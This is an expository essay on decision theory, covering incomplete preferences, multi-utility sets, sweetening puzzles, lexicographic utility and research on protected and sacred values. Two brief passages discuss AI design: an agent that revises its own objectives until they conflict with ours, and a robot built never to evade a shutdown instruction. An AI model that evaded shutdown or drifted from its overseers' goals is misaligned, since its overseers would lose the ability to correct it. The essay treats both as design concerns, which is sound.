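Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, treats each preference that an agent states as a constraint on her utilities. An interviewer could start with every function that gives W a utility of 1 and N a utility of 0, then discard those that conflict with the agent's answers. Her preference for C over a 20% chance of W means that C is worth at least 0.2. Her preference for a 50% chance of W over C means that C is worth at most 0.5. Suppose she is also still indifferent between a fair coin toss between C and F and a 35% chance of W. Then the utilities of C and F must add up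 to 0.7, and the remaining functions are

u(W) = 1, u(C) = t, u(F) = 0.7 − t, u(N) = 0

where t can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. She may be unsure how much a calling matters compared with a family, but any value she takes from one she gives to the other.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set like this can represent an agent's preferences exactly if they satisfy the expected utility axioms other than completeness. In this *multi-utility representation*, one lottery is at least as good to her as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. She prefers the first lottery if its expected utility is also higher on at least one function, and she is indifferent if the two are equal on all of them. If some functions rank the first lottery higher and others rank the second higher,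 she neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

The agent's indifference probability for C becomes a range. A gamble with a chance p of W scores p on every function, while C scores t, which varies between functions. She prefers C when p is 20% or less and the gamble when p is 50% or more. In between, C scores higher on some functions and the gamble scores higher on others.

The set also explains why sweetening has no effect. Suppose the slightly better salary in C+ adds 0.01 to the utility of C on every function. She prefers C+ to C because C+ scores higher on all of them, even though their ranges overlap. But C+ still scores below F when t is 0.2 and above it when t is 0.5. The sweetening would have to be worth at least 0.3 to make her prefer C+ to F.

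Her preferences are holistic on every function in the set, because W is always worth 0.3 more than C and F added together. So she can be certain that a calling and a family are worth more together than separately, even if she doesn't know how to divide the rest of the value between them.

Dubra and colleagues also showed that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, although different sets can represent the same preferences. Here, the two functions with t at 0.2 and 0.5 are enough to represent the agent's preferences, because every other function in the range is a weighted average of those two and agrees with them whenever they agree with each other. It can matter that finitely many functions are enough. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but true for preferences defined by finitely many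 linear functions, or under a stronger continuity axiom.

We can also leave out the endpoints. When t is 0.2, C and a 20% chance of W score the same, although she prefers C, so this function is not of Aumann's kind. If t is strictly between 0.2 and 0.5, the set represents the same preferences and every function in it respects all of them. Gorno (2017) proved in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that we can always choose the functions this way.

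The theorem needs a different version of continuity. The agent prefers C to a 20% chance of W, and she prefers that gamble to N. Under the earlier axiom, she would still have to prefer C to the gamble if C came with a small enough risk of N. She doesn't, because when t is 0.2, C with any risk of N scores below 0.2. Under the version for sets, if every lottery in a series is at least as good as Y, and the series converges to X, then X must be at least as good as Y.

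For a finite number of outcomes, such as the four lives, nothing else is required. Infinitely many outcomes are harder. Dubra and colleagues used a strong form of continuity to cover cases such as a salary that can take any value between two limits. Leonetti, in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives conditions that work for any outcomes that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and shows that they are not always enough for larger collections. McCarthy and colleagues found this surprising, since the preferences satisfy both independence and a standard continuity axiom. They proved that adding a condition that limits how complicated the preferences can be is enough to guarantee a set of utility functions.

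### Artificial agents with several reward functions

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) suggests building an AI agent that chooses with a set of utility functions. Engineers usually combine an agent's objectives into a weighted sum instead. The planner in a self-driving car, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. An agent that uses a weighted sum has complete preferences, so it cannot identify two options as incomparable.

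Some systems instead list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang points out that this does not identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both appear on such a list, since only the second provides cake, but nobody would find it hard to choose between them.

Wang's proposed agent has several reward functions that weigh its objectives slightly differently, and it prefers one option to another only when all the functions rank that option higher. When the functions disagree, slightly improving one option will usually leave them in disagreement, so the agent would pass the small-improvement test. Wang has not tested this conceptual proposal. The agent also could not settle a hard choice by deliberating until it cared about different things, as people sometimes do. Wang doubts that current systems can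 do this the way people do, and is unsure whether we should want them to, because an agent that revises its own objectives may end up with ones that conflict with ours.

The person an AI system is helping may have incomplete preferences too. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a model in which a robot learns a person's preferences from her choices and can act or leave the decision to her. They prove that the robot always leaves a fully rational person in control. But the proof does not cover someone who looks irrational because she has been forced to choose between options she cannot compare. They conclude that the robot should not assume her preferences are complete.

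### When no option wins on every function

An agent whose functions disagree still has to do something. Let S be a modest life, with a pleasant enough job and a few relatives nearby, that scores 0.34 on every function. If she has to choose between C, F and S, the scores are as follows:

| Option | t = 0.2 | t = 0.35 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
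| S | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Under the rule of *maximality*, she may choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. This permits all three lives. C scores below S when t is 0.2, and F scores below S when t is 0.5, so she prefers neither of them to S.

Under a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, an option must be best on at least one function. This rules out S because the scores of C and F add up to 0.7, so the higher of the two is always at least 0.35.

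Which rule is better depends partly on why her preferences are incomplete. If she has a definite utility function but does not know it, or if it is vague which function is hers, then S is not the best option under any function that might be hers, and choosing it looks like a mistake. But if C and F are truly incomparable with S, the functions are only a way of recording her preferences. None of them is a candidate for her real values, and she has no preference that counts against S.

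E-admissibility also depends on which functions we put in the set. If we replace S with a life that scores 0.36 on every function, the rule permits that life because it is best when t is 0.35. If the set contains only the functions with t at 0.2 and 0.5, the rule forbids the life because it is best on neither, even though the two sets represent exactly the same preferences. To use the rule, someone therefore has to say more about the functions than can be inferred from her preferences, or else always include the weighted averages.

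A cautious agent might compare the worst scores instead. She would then have to choose S, because its worst score is 0.34 and the other two can fall to 0.2. This rule requires scores from different functions to be comparable, which they are here only because we gave W a utility of 1 and N a utility of 0 in every function. She could also average the functions. If she treats every value of t as equally likely, C and F each get 0.35. But she then has a single utility function again, so any sweetening would break the tie.

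The disagreement about S disappears if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between C and F. The toss scores 0.35 on every function, so it beats S on all of them and maximality no longer permits S. This result generalizes to any case with finitely many options and a set that contains its endpoints and every weighted average of its functions. In such a case, if an option is not best on any function, then by von Neumann's minimax theorem some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. A defender of S can still ask why the agent should prefer the toss to S when she prefers neither C nor F to S.

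### Sealed envelopes

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a related puzzle in 2010, now known as *opaque sweetening*. A coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains C and which contains F. The agent doesn't know the result, but she knows that someone has added a slightly better salary to whichever life is in the second envelope. F+ is F with the better salary.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
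| Plain | C | F |
| Sweetened | F+ | C+ |

If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between C and F+. If it landed tails, she is choosing between F and C+. She has no preference in either case. But the plain envelope scores 0.35 on every utility function and the sweetened one scores 0.36, so she prefers the sweetened one.

We can defend this preference without any utility functions. A third envelope could contain C+ on heads and F+ on tails. She prefers it to the plain envelope, because it gives her the same life with a better salary whichever way the coin landed. The sweetened envelope gives her the same two lives as the third, with the same chances, so she should be indifferent between those two envelopes. By transitivity, she should prefer the sweetened envelope to the plain one.

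The case against preferring the sweetened envelope is that she already knows she would have no preference if she looked inside, whichever way the coin had landed. It seems odd to form one by staying ignorant. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, discusses a principle that captures this thought, the *Never Worse Principle*. If one option never does worse than another, an agent should not prefer the other. The plain envelope never does worse than the sweetened one, so under this principle she should not prefer the sweetened one.

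Doody argues that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences and obeys this principle will violate transitivity. The agent would then be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her worse off. Agents with incomplete preferences already face a different money pump, but Doody thinks the one against intransitive preferences is more serious.

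It is better to give up the principle. If she looked inside, she would not wish she had taken the plain envelope. She would find either life acceptable, so her view after looking gives her no reason to refuse the better salary now.

### Preferring the toss to S

The envelope example does not show whether the agent should prefer a coin toss between C and F to the modest life S, because the sweetened envelope contains better versions of the lives in the plain one, while S is not a worse version of either C or F.

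Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that distinguishes the two cases. Under *Negative Dominance*, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not come from the same coin result. The axiom allows her to prefer the sweetened envelope, since she prefers F+ to F, but forbids her to prefer the toss to S, since she prefers neither C nor F to S. Her set of functions violates the axiom because it ranks the toss above S.

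The axiom is plausible because the agent will end up with either C or F, and she prefers neither to what she would give up. When preferences are complete, the axiom follows from the principle, which nearly everyone accepts, that one lottery cannot be better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

Lederman shows that the conflict is not limited to cases like S. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She prefers neither of two trades to keeping what she has: gaining four apples for two oranges, or gaining four oranges for two apples. She is neutral about risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake, so a fair toss between gaining and losing four apples is exactly as good to her as no change, and the same goes for oranges. The independence axiom then leads to trouble:

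1. A lottery with a 25% chance each of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges is as good to her as no change.
2. If she also gains four oranges whenever she loses apples, and four apples whenever she loses oranges, the lottery is better than no change.
3. In two of the four results, she now has four extra oranges, with her apples either unchanged or down by four. An even chance of these is as good as gaining four oranges for two apples.
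4. In the other two results, she has four extra apples, with her oranges either unchanged or down by four. An even chance of these is as good as gaining four apples for two oranges.
5. So she prefers an even chance of the two trades to no change, although she prefers neither trade to no change. This violates Negative Dominance.

Lederman also proves versions of the result with weaker assumptions. The consumer can have firm views about many exchanges, as long as she cannot rank the trades that the argument uses. She can also dislike risk or value each extra apple less than the last. There is still a three-way conflict between independence, Negative Dominance and preferences with gaps on both sides, where she is unsure both about giving up apples for oranges and about giving up oranges for apples.

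### Whether holists can avoid the conflict

The argument about fruit assumes that more apples are always better, however many oranges there are. Someone with holistic values may deny the equivalent claim about her ideals. In an example of Chang's that Lederman discusses, a murder-mystery epilogue gives *Pride and Prejudice* more literary merit in one respect but makes it a worse novel. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that we can count balance as a further respect in which the novel gets worse. But Lederman notes that this reply conflicts with another assumption in his more general version of the argument, that any level of one feature can occur with any level of the others. A novel cannot be perfectly balanced if its other features are badly out of proportion.

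This objection does not help our agent, because her preference for the toss over S does not depend on features. She said that a toss between C and F is exactly as good as a 35% chance of W, and she prefers that chance to S, so by transitivity she must prefer the toss to S.

She could withdraw that answer. If the utilities of C and F can each be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, independently, the toss can have any utility from 0.2 to 0.5 and she has no preference between it and S. Lederman proves that a set of utility functions can satisfy Negative Dominance if it is varied enough in this way. A holist might welcome this, since she has to judge each life as a new whole and may see no reason why a higher value for one should mean a lower value for the other. But she would also be less sure of her holism, because the utilities of C and F could then add up to anything from 0.4 to 1, and having both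 might be worth as much as 0.6 more than their sum or no more than their sum.

### What to give up

An agent who keeps her answer about the toss violates Negative Dominance. Giving up independence would not help her, because the step to preferring the toss uses only transitivity. Lederman's results leave three choices for agents like the consumer. Some philosophers will take the results as a further reason to think that rational preferences are complete. Others will reject Negative Dominance and keep the sets of utility functions. Lederman explores the third choice, restricting independence.

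In Lederman's theory, an agent who can rank all the possible results of a lottery against one another values the lottery at its average. Suppose the consumer has an even chance of gaining four of each fruit or losing two of each. On average, she gains one of each, and she prefers this lottery to no change. An even chance of the two trades has the same average, but she has no preference between it and no change, because she cannot rank either trade against what she has now. Lederman proves that this theory is consistent with Negative Dominance. The theory also allows the agent to take the sweetened envelope.

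One drawback of the theory is that the preferences it describes violate independence. The consumer finds a fair toss for four apples as good as no change, and likewise a fair toss for four oranges, but not a lottery that gives her one toss or the other. People who reject independence usually say that mixing lotteries can make an agent less secure, but Lederman does not see how this could explain the violation here. Another drawback is that he has found no formula for these preferences.

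Holism about outcomes does not explain it either. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences over mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar would satisfy independence, but the possible results of a lottery do not blend in this way.

*On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences Over Risky Alternatives* (2008), by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, uses utility intervals instead of sets of functions. Lederman points out that one of its axioms is stronger than Negative Dominance. If an agent cannot compare C with F+, or F with C+, the axiom implies that she cannot compare the two envelopes. She would then have no preference for the better salary, which seems a lot to give up to avoid preferring the toss to S.

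Whether that preference is a problem depends again on the source of the gap. Suppose it is vague how much a calling matters compared with a family. However this is made precise, at least one of C and F is better than S, since one of them always scores 0.35 or more. So it is definitely true that the toss could give her something better than S, though there is no definite answer about which life that is. She would violate Negative Dominance as stated but could still accept the idea behind it. If C and F are instead incomparable with S, or on a par with it, neither is better than S in any sense. She would then be giving up S for a toss that cannot give her anything better, and the scores of 0.35 and 0.34 do not explain why she should.

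## Values that no chance of gain can offset

An agent may have no indifference probability even though she always knows which option she prefers. Suppose the agent has her original utilities, 0.3 for C (the life with only a calling) and 0.4 for F (the life with only a family). Add a fifth outcome, B, in which she betrays her ideal by deserting her family for her work. She considers B far worse than N, the life with neither. She prefers W, the life with both, to C, but she would not accept even the smallest chance of B to get W.

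### A complete ranking without continuity

These preferences violate continuity. She prefers W to C and C to B, so the axiom requires her to prefer some gamble between W and B to having C for certain. But she turns down even a 99.9999% chance of W if the gamble otherwise gives her B. She prefers C whenever the probability of W is below 1, and W when it is 1, so she is never indifferent. Her ranking can still be complete, because she can answer every question an interviewer asks, and it can also satisfy transitivity and independence.

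No utility for B fits her answers. Since she prefers C to a 99% chance of W, B's utility must be below −69. She also refuses a one-in-a-million chance of B, so it must be below about −700,000, and she refuses a one-in-a-billion chance, so it must be below about −700 million. Because she refuses any chance of B, however small, no finite number is low enough. Minus infinity does not work either, because every lottery with any chance of B would then have a utility of minus infinity. She would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of B and an even chance, and she isn't.

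Her original utilities still fit her choices among W, F, C and N, and fail only for gambles that involve B. But an interviewer who used B as the worst outcome would record a score of 1 for each of C, F and N, just as a health interviewer does for patients who refuse every risk of death.

Grilo (2025) defends continuity in the forum post *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises* with an example about money. Someone prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to $1. Grilo argues that if there were no tipping point between preferring the $10 and preferring a gamble on the other two sums, she would have to be insensitive to a rising chance of the better prize and a falling chance of the worse one. Our agent is sensitive to such changes, since she prefers a 99.9999% chance of W to a 99% chance, but she would not give up C for either. In a comment on the post, Michael St. Jules objects that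 some harms may be infinitely worse than others, for instance when suffering becomes unbearable.

He also shows that continuity can fail if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. We could then replace the dollar prizes of the St. Petersburg lottery with outcomes whose utility doubles in the same way, which would make its expected utility infinite. Any chance of playing this lottery, with N otherwise, is then better than C, while N alone is not. Again there is no point of indifference, but for the opposite reason, since even the smallest chance of the gain is worth taking. Anyone who applies continuity to lotteries with infinitely many prizes therefore has to put a limit on utility. Our agent does not face this problem because it has only five outcomes.

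### Lists of numbers

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences can be represented numerically without continuity if each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. Under *lexicographic expected utility*, we average each number on the list separately and compare two lotteries by their first averages. We look at the second averages only if the first are exactly equal, and so on down the list, as a dictionary orders words by their letters.

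Two numbers are enough for the agent. We can call them a betrayal score and a life score.

| Outcome | Betrayal score | Life score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |
| N | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 |

The life score for B could be any number, because it is used only when two lotteries have the same chance of B, and then it adds the same amount to both.

Now suppose she has to choose between two lotteries. One almost certainly gives her W, and the other almost certainly gives her N, but each has a tiny chance of B.

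| Lottery | Chance of B | Average betrayal score | Average life score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, otherwise B | 2 in a billion | −0.000000002 | 0.999999998 |
| N, otherwise B | 1 in a billion | −0.000000001 | 0 |

She must take N. The difference of one in a billion decides the matter, and the calling and the family count for nothing.

Real options almost never have exactly the same chance of leading to a betrayal. Moving to another city, accepting a promotion or making a new friend will each change that chance by more than one in a billion. So the life score, which contains everything else she cares about, would almost never affect what she does. Worse, she can desert a family for her work only if she has both. The life with the smallest chance of B is probably N, so if she gave absolute priority to not betraying her ideal, she would avoid living by it.

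An enormous but finite aversion to B has very different consequences. Suppose she would accept up to a one-in-10-million chance of B to move from C to W, and is indifferent at exactly that chance. Then B has a utility of about −7 million. In the choice above, the extra one-in-a-billion chance of B lowers her expected utility by 0.007, far less than the gap of 1 between W and N, so she takes W. Both versions of the agent would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of B, so an interviewer who stopped there could not tell them apart.

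Benavoli and colleagues want to use lexicographic utilities in AI systems. They consider a robot that should never evade an instruction to shut down, whatever it could achieve by staying on. No finite penalty guarantees this if the value of the task can be large enough, so they give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task. But if the robot ranks its actions by their probability of leading to disobedience, then, as with the agent, a minute difference in that probability would override the task.

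### Anger at the comparison

Psychologists have studied people who talk about their values much as this agent does. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that these values come from rules about action, so people care about taking part in a transaction and not just about its results.

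*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines *sacred values* as those that a moral community treats as having infinite significance and refuses to compare with ordinary values. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, usually money. In the first experiment, politically active students judged routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either, while socialists disliked even some of the routine purchases, so the line between sacred and ordinary depends on the community.

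In their second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, who runs health care management at a hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny.

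| Version of the story | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| Money or Johnny, quick decision | 3.23 |
| Money or Johnny, long deliberation | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy, quick decision | 4.37 |
| Johnny or another boy, long deliberation | 3.18 |

So people admired careful thought when a life was at stake on each side and resented it when one side was money. Their outrage also depended on what Robert chose. In the taboo version, it averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that uses the case to argue for putting a consistent price on lives, overstates the finding when it reports that most subjects were angry at Robert for even considering the question.

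None of this shows that anyone's preferences violate continuity, because the participants were judging somebody else and the odds did not vary. But it does suggest a reason to distrust refusals in a standard gamble. An interviewer who asks the agent what chance of B she would accept is asking her to do what made people angry at Robert, and to do it repeatedly as the odds change, so she may refuse because she objects to the exercise.

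Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, also reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic, for example by saying that the hospital's new equipment might save other children. Some of these people may have learned a fact about the outcomes that the original description omitted. Others may only have found an acceptable way to talk about the same choice, in which case their earlier refusals are weak evidence of their preferences.

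### How refusals bend when the risk is small

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, tested whether people mean it when they say no benefit could justify an action. They first read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. Students said the action was never acceptable in 57% of cases. In a later experiment, some subjects had to try to imagine a benefit that would justify each action. Absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% for the actions they had thought about, and stayed almost the same for the others. Some refusals were evidently generalisations people had made without considering extreme cases.

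Two further experiments varied the risk, which bears more directly on continuity. In one, 49 people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the harms from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. After rating each combination of a benefit and a harm at various probabilities, people said whether the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm. Baron and Leshner counted this answer, and the rarer answer that the wheat was unacceptable even without harm, as protected values. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

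| Chance of the harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values were also sensitive to the benefit. At the smallest risk, their approval fell from 43% to 13% when the chance of the benefit fell from certainty to 10%. Someone with lexicographic preferences would refuse every risk whatever the benefit, so these people were not following the rule they endorsed. But in 57% of cases, they turned down a one-in-10-million risk of harm for a certain benefit. Some might have accepted a one-in-a-billion risk. Others may have objected to the wheat itself, since in 4% of all cases people called it unacceptable even if there was no harm.

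Baron and Leshner considered that people might treat very small chances as zero, which would let someone hold an absolute value and still accept a one-in-10-million risk. To check, they asked another 52 people about harms such as the extinction of an animal species, and varied both the probability and the number of occurrences, from 1 to 125. If a protected value were absolute, the number should not matter, but it affected answers about as much as it did for ordinary values. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the questionnaire did not let anyone give a higher rating to a worse case. Any variation in a person's answers therefore had to go in the expected direction.

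Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest that researchers could measure trade-offs at small risks and extrapolate to larger ones, as we did to get a utility of −7 million for B. They leave open whether the people concerned would accept the extrapolation. The agent might well object, since the extrapolation assumes that she weighs a 50% chance of B as 5 million times as bad as a one-in-10-million chance, and she has told us only about the smaller chance.

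### Offers that make a deal worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people who had more at stake than laboratory subjects do in imaginary wheat. Their homes and land were in dispute. The sample included 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the compromises on offer, but some also said that no benefit to their people could justify them. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

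Each person responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, settlers considered giving up 99% of the West Bank. One version included only that, another added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years, and the third added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. The money made ordinary opponents less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In some of the other experiments, the added benefit was a life free from the threat of violence, which also backfired. A symbolic concession from the other side reduced the absolutists' anger, even though it did not make them more confident that the deal would succeed.

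Lexicographic preferences do not predict that absolutists would react worse to a deal when money was added. If the land has absolute priority, $100 billion cannot make up for losing it, but losing it with the money should be no worse than losing it without. The absolutists reacted as though the payment had turned a concession into a sale, which is a different outcome. Ginges and colleagues say that sacred values need not be infinitely valuable, because people can weigh them against each other. Their experiments measured anger and support for violence, so they do not show which deals people would eventually accept.

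A more recent study, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, suggests that many Israelis and Palestinians would accept some deals. It used representative samples of both groups to evaluate 256 possible deals and found 55 that both groups valued above the status quo. The most popular ones included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, the release of prisoners, and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. However, a group can value a deal above the status quo overall even if a minority would refuse any such deal, and *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, warns that trying to buy off the most committed fighters could backfire.

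### The argument from everyday risk

People who call a human life priceless still drive to the shops, even though every trip carries a small chance of killing someone. Baron and Leshner give the example of crossing a street to collect $1,000. If a death were infinitely worse than losing $1,000, even a tiny chance of death should stop us from crossing. Anyone who crosses seems to accept some risk of death for the money, and therefore to have an indifference probability.

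Baron and Leshner add that repeating a decision turns a probability into a frequency. If a government accepts a 10% chance of losing a species each time it approves a certain kind of project, after enough projects about a tenth will have wiped out a species. An official who thinks no benefit can compensate for such a loss cannot defend the policy by pointing out that each project will probably do no harm.

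The same argument applies to B. If the agent starts a family and keeps a demanding job, there is some chance that she will one day desert the family for the job. By going ahead, she accepts a chance of B in order to have W, although she said she would accept none.

People's actions are not conclusive evidence of their values, because they may regret a risk they took rather than give up the value it violated. Driving to buy food is also a poor test, since people need food and staying at home has its own dangers. A better test would be a risk that someone knowingly takes for a minor pleasure and would still defend after thinking about it. Many of us would defend a drive to the beach, which is strong evidence that we do not give life absolute priority, though it does not show which other attitude we have.

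### Other ways to understand a refusal

The agent can concede that B is only enormously bad, or she can insist that the argument is based on a misunderstanding of her refusal. Her answer determines whether she has an indifference probability for C when the alternative is a gamble between W and B.

| What the refusal means | Indifference probability for C | Axiom at risk |
|---|---|---|
| B has absolute priority | none | continuity |
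| B is enormously but finitely bad | exists, very close to 1 | none |
| She has a duty not to betray | the duty does not supply one | completeness |
| Tiny chances of B do not count | a switching point without indifference | independence |
| Comparing would be a betrayal | none | completeness |

A duty not to betray is different from a wish to make betrayal as unlikely as possible. Suppose that breaking one promise today would prevent the agent from breaking five next year. If she wants to break as few promises as possible, she will break this one, but if she has a duty to keep her promises, she may not. Many people seem to think of protected values as duties. Baron and Leshner note that people who want to protect forests tend to say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. In their experiment, people with more protected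 values were also less willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one of the same kind; the correlation across subjects was 0.35.

On this view, getting married is not a betrayal, even though it makes one possible. The agent can rule out any act that is itself a betrayal and use her utilities for W, F, C and N to choose among the rest. David Mathers points out in the discussion of Grilo's post that an outcome can include what a person does, so a theory that forbids certain acts might still satisfy all four axioms. But the agent's duty also has to cover risk. Knowingly taking a job that gives her an even chance of deserting her family seems to breach it, while taking one with a one-in-a-billion chance does not. If the risk she may take depends on how much she stands to gain, she has an indifference probability after all; otherwise, she has a fixed threshold.

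A threshold would let her ignore any chance of B below, say, one in 10 million. She could then drive, marry and work without contradicting herself. But she would not be indifferent at the threshold, because just below it she would treat the gamble as though it were W and strongly prefer it to C, and just above it she would refuse it. She would also switch at the same point if the certain option were F or N, so the threshold would not measure how good any of these lives is.

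Ignoring small chances also violates independence. The axiom requires her to prefer W for certain to W with a one-in-a-billion chance of B, because the two options differ only in whether she gets W or B in that one-in-a-billion case. Small risks accumulate, so if she takes a one-in-20-million risk 20,000 times, her total risk is about one in 1,000, far above the threshold. She would accept each risk separately but refuse the same risks combined, so her choices would depend on how she divides her life into decisions.

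Finally, the refusal may express who she is rather than how she ranks things. Tetlock and colleagues call this *constitutive incommensurability*, an idea they take partly from Raz. Some relationships require us to deny that certain things can be compared, so anyone who puts a price on a friendship is no longer a proper friend. If the agent sees her family this way, she will not look for the chance of B that would make the risk of W worth taking, because looking would itself be a small betrayal. She can still take everyday risks, such as driving to the shops, because they don't require her to compare her children's value with that of groceries.

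People with protected values were angrier when money was involved, but they do compare one protected value with another. In an experiment by Baron and Leshner, people imagined being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, they said in 66% of cases that cutting either one to spare the other would not be immoral. They were also about twice as likely as with ordinary values to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% against 12%). So people may refuse to compare only in some kinds of exchange, and may find it easier to keep refusing if they do not expect to face a conflict.

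An agent who refuses to compare would still take C if she had to choose, and so would an agent who gives absolute priority to avoiding B. An interviewer could distinguish them by asking whether a one-in-a-billion chance of B is better than a two-in-a-billion chance. The agent who gives absolute priority to avoiding B will immediately say yes, while one who thinks that weighing a betrayal is already a betrayal may object to this question too.

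## When the gamble changes the outcome

So far we have assumed that a life is worth the same to the agent whether or not she wins it in a lottery. The standard gamble relies on this. An interviewer asks her what chance of W, the life with a calling and a family, would be as good as C, the life with only a calling. If she cares how she came by her family, then W won in a lottery is a different prize from the W she values, and her answer no longer measures the utility of C.

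### Adding up possible results

The independence axiom allows the agent to be a holist about lives but not about lotteries. Her utility function adds 0.3 when a life has both a calling and a family, but a lottery gets no extra term for the combination of its heads and tails prizes.

The economist Paul Samuelson defended this requirement in 1952. A coin cannot land both heads and tails, so he saw no reason why the prize on one side should affect a choice between prizes on the other. John Broome later asked how an outcome that never happens could change the value of one that does.

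But people do seem to care about what might have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) give an example in *Counterfactual Desirability* of someone who chooses an exciting but insecure job over a dull, safe one and ends up unemployed. Unemployment may be worse for her because she could have had the safe job.

### A toss better than either prize

The economist Peter Diamond published the best-known example of this kind in 1967. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal needs and equal rights to treatment. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright.

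| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Give it to Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Toss for it | Ann | Bob |

Tossing a coin for the kidney differs from giving it to Ann only if the coin lands tails, when Bob gets it. Under independence, someone who prefers the toss to giving it to Ann must therefore prefer giving it to Bob over Ann. By the same reasoning, someone who prefers the toss to giving it to Bob must prefer Ann over Bob. Preferring the toss to both options is therefore inconsistent under independence. No utilities can represent that preference either, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two options' utilities, and an average cannot exceed both numbers.

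Diamond was criticising an argument for utilitarianism by John Harsanyi. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) explains Harsanyi's proof that if individual and social preferences all obey expected utility theory, and society respects any preference that everyone shares, then social utility is a sum of individual utilities. If the kidney is worth 1 to each patient, the toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which is the same total as giving the kidney to one patient outright. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefansson 2023) examines which attitudes to risk and inequality would be consistent with preferring the toss. One possibility is that each patient values a half chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney, but then the patients do not maximise expected utility either.

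Mark Machina, another economist, gave this example in 1989. A mother has one treat to give to either her son or her daughter. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If the daughter wins, the son can point out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again, but his mother replies that he has had his chance.

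Her reply is sensible, but it means she values "my daughter gets the treat" differently before and after a toss. Critics worry that people with such preferences will not carry out their own plans. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that this debate has mostly been about aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities, although the same worry applies to fairness.

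A chance can matter even to someone who does not want the prize. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) gives the example of a father who plans to give a spare watch to one of his children. Another child, who has no particular use for a watch, is outraged, but is satisfied when the father agrees to toss a coin for it.

### Caring about the spread

In 1953, Maurice Allais found a different conflict with independence. The lotteries below each have 100 tickets, of which one wins.

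| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Small risk | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| 34% chance | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |
| 33% chance | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |

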